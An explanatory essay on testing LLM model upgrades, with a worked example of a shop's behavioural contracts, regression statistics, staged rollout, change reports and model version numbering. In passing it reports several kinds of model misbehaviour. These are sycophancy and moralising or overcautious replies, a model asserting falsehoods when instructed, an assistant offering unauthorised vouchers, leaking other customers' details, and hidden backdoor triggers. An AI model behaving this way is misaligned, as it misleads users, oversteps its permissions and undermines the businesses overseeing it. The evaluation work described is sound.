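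One example contract requires an assistant that writes database code to pass more than 95 percent of its functional tests, format its output correctly every time and commit no security violations. No finite number of tests can establish that the last two requirements are met. Even if 100 security tests find no violations, the true rate could still be 3 percent, so a contract should state a limit that the customer can test.

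The researchers tested the idea with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran each prompt three to five times. Code for logins and databases stayed fairly stable, but structured output did not. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the others wrote Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that a client might not expect.

They also found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and they suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. With so few runs, chance is at least as likely to explain the difference. The researchers ran the trial by hand on Claude's website and chose their thresholds by intuition, so it shows that a small team can use the method, but it doesn't measure how many bad upgrades the method would prevent.

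### One shop's upgrade

Take an invented online shop whose assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month. It can look up orders and approve refunds of up to 100 dollars. The provider will retire the current model in twelve weeks, so the shop writes these contracts for its successor:

- Refund decisions may be at most 2 percentage points worse for any category of goods.
- At most 0.5 percent of refund records may have an invalid format.
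- If someone tries to get another customer's details, the assistant may reveal them in at most 0.1 percent of attempts.

The shop first checks the declared parts, which takes an hour. The new version rejects the `temperature` parameter, and its tokenizer turns the same conversations into 20 percent more tokens, which would raise the monthly bill from 2,000 to 2,400 dollars. The shop removes the parameter, accepts the higher bill and continues. If the new version had not supported the order lookup, the shop would have stopped and looked for another model.

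The shop next runs the test for any change at all. A model with a new name has almost certainly changed, so the shop tests the old version to find out whether it can still rely on answers it saved last month. It collects ten new answers to each of 25 prompts and compares them with the saved ones. The p-value is 0.4, which gives no sign of a change, so the shop keeps the saved answers as its baseline. If the provider had described the upgrade as routine maintenance, the shop would also have tested the new version against the old one, and a result with no sign of a change would have justified a shorter regression suite.

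The regression suite costs a few dollars to run and several days to write:

| Category | Prompts | Old version failed | New version failed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds for unwanted goods | 800 | 56 | 34 | Pass |
| Refunds for damaged goods | 200 | 8 | 22 | Stop |
| Format of refund records | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Attempts to get another customer's details | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | Pass |

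The new version makes more correct refund decisions overall, 944 out of 1,000 compared with 936. But it is 7 percentage points worse on damaged goods, with 18 negative flips and 4 positive ones. McNemar's statistic for those flips is 8.9, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The shop reads the 18 failures and finds that the new version asks for a photo even when the courier has already confirmed the damage. The shop adds a sentence about this to the system prompt. Because it wrote the sentence to fix these particular cases, it needs different cases to test it. On 1,000 fresh requests about damaged goods, there are 27 negative flips and 25 positive ones. The new version is now 0.2 points worse, and the shop can be 95 percent confident that the true gap is below 1.4 points, which satisfies the contract. With 200 requests and the same flip rates, that limit would have been about 2.9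 points, and the shop could not have approved the upgrade.

The test on customers' details shows why it helps to aim some prompts at serious risks. If 1 conversation in 100 contains an attempt to get someone else's details, 3,000 random conversations would include only about 30 attempts. By writing 3,000 attempts, the shop can put an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate, or about one leak a month, as long as those attempts resemble real ones. It also changes the lookup tool to return only the logged-in customer's orders. This protects customers whatever the model does, which no test of the model could assure.

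For the open-ended search, the shop replays 1,000 recent conversations with both versions and has a tool describe the differences. Most are harmless, such as more headings. But the new version offered unhappy customers a 5-dollar voucher in 15 conversations, and the old one never did. At that rate, the shop would give away about 7,500 dollars a month. The shop forbids vouchers in the system prompt, reruns the whole suite in case the edit affected something else, and replays another 3,000 conversations. It finds no vouchers, which limits the rate to 0.1 percent and the cost to about 500 dollars a month. The shop accepts this and adds a voucher test to its suite.

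The model is hosted, so the shop can't compare the internals. A bank or hospital that ran an open-weight model might compare them at this point, especially if it suspected tampering. The shop keeps the 100-dollar limit on refunds because it has not ruled out a hidden trigger.

The shop then gives the new version to 5 percent of customers, chosen at random, while the others stay on the old one. This staged release tests what the replays could not, including long conversations and live tools. The shop decides in advance to stop if the share of conversations that the assistant passes to a human rises by more than 2 percentage points. It doesn't rely on customers' ratings, which had favoured the flattering GPT-4o update.

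After two weeks and about 2,300 conversations, the share is 11 percent with the new version and 8 percent with the old. The shop switches everyone back to the old version, which takes only minutes because the old model name, system prompt and settings were kept together. The transferred conversations show that the new version tends to give up on long discussions about orders with several parcels. The replays missed this because they tested only one reply at a time.

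The shop fixes the instructions and repeats the suite and the trial. This time the share is 8.4 percent, and the shop can be 95 percent confident that the true increase is below 2 points. It moves 25 percent of customers to the new version, and then all of them. This has taken nine weeks, and the shop has three more in which it can return to the old version. If it had started a month later, the old version would have been gone before the rollout finished. Even a quick rollback can't recover refunds that the assistant has already paid.

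### What a change report should contain

JDiff's report on a library needs little explanation of its method, because anyone who runs the tool on the same two releases with the same settings will get the same list. A report on two models depends on the prompts, the settings and chance, so it has to describe them:

| Item | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Versions and dates | Both full model names, and the days on which each was tested |
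| Prompts | 1,000 fresh refund requests about damaged goods, drawn at random from the past year |
| Settings | System prompt, reasoning effort and available tools |
| Chance variation | How often the old version disagreed with itself |
| Differences found | Vouchers in 15 of 1,000 conversations before the prompt was edited |
| Differences ruled out | Damaged-goods decisions more than 1.4 points worse |
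| Not tested | Languages other than English, and hidden triggers |

The row on differences ruled out needs a range, which Kaplan gives for every negative result. "No significant difference" is not enough, because a very small test will hardly ever find a significant difference. With reasoning on, for example, the drift in the Qwen model trained on 75 percent harmful advice was within 3 percentage points in either direction. A reader who saw that range without the reasoning setting would not suspect the large drift that appeared with reasoning off.

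Kaplan also recommends keeping every answer so that someone can apply a better judge later. A shop that discovers the voucher problem in June could then check whether it already existed in March.

### Version numbers for models

Model names often look like semantic version numbers but don't follow the rules of semantic versioning. Under those rules, Claude Fable 5.2 would have needed a new major number, because clients can no longer force a tool call.

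Providers could easily number a model's interface this way. To number its behaviour, they would need to define a breaking change, and a set of contracts can supply that definition. A version that violated a contract would get a new major number. One that met all the existing contracts and added a tested ability would get a new minor number, and one that only corrected violations would get a new patch number.

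Such a number would be meaningful only alongside the tests behind it and their limits. It would also depend on the customer. The new version's photo requirement was a breaking change for the shop, but a company that uses the same model to translate manuals would not notice it. A provider could publish a general set of contracts and base its version numbers on them, while customers with other needs could keep their own contracts.

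Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Liu and colleagues to base version numbers on behavioural fingerprints, which summarise how a model performs across a range of tasks. Chishti and colleagues object that this works only for someone who controls the model. Ristea and Mavroudis hold that any claim about a system requires a stable link between the system and its name. If a version number can refer to different configurations from one day to the next, it can't guarantee compatibility, however carefully the provider has defined it.

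### What providers publish

Release announcements mostly describe improvements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports better coding, reasoning and vision, output up to 30 percent faster than the previous version's, and a lower price. These details help customers decide whether to try the model but don't cover what might go wrong.

System cards are much closer to change reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares the new model with named predecessors and includes regressions. Compared with recent Claude models, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often and was more likely to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt instructed it to. Without access to sources, it declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct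 and more incorrect answers. An average score would have hidden that last change because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy had fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6, but that excessively discouraging or moralising replies had become slightly more common. A company that offers career advice could use these results to decide what to test first.

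Chishti and colleagues complain that providers rarely disclose regressions or publish machine-readable compatibility information. Anthropic discloses some regressions in its cards. But the cards' summaries often use words such as "slightly" and "somewhat", which a customer can't compare with a threshold, and a card about general safety can't cover one shop's refund policy.

Williams and colleagues suggest that providers publish a forecast rate for each kind of misbehaviour before a release and the measured rate afterwards. Customers could then judge how far to trust the next forecast. For one misbehaviour, using the browser as a calculator, customers would have learned that the true rate was 21 times the predicted one.
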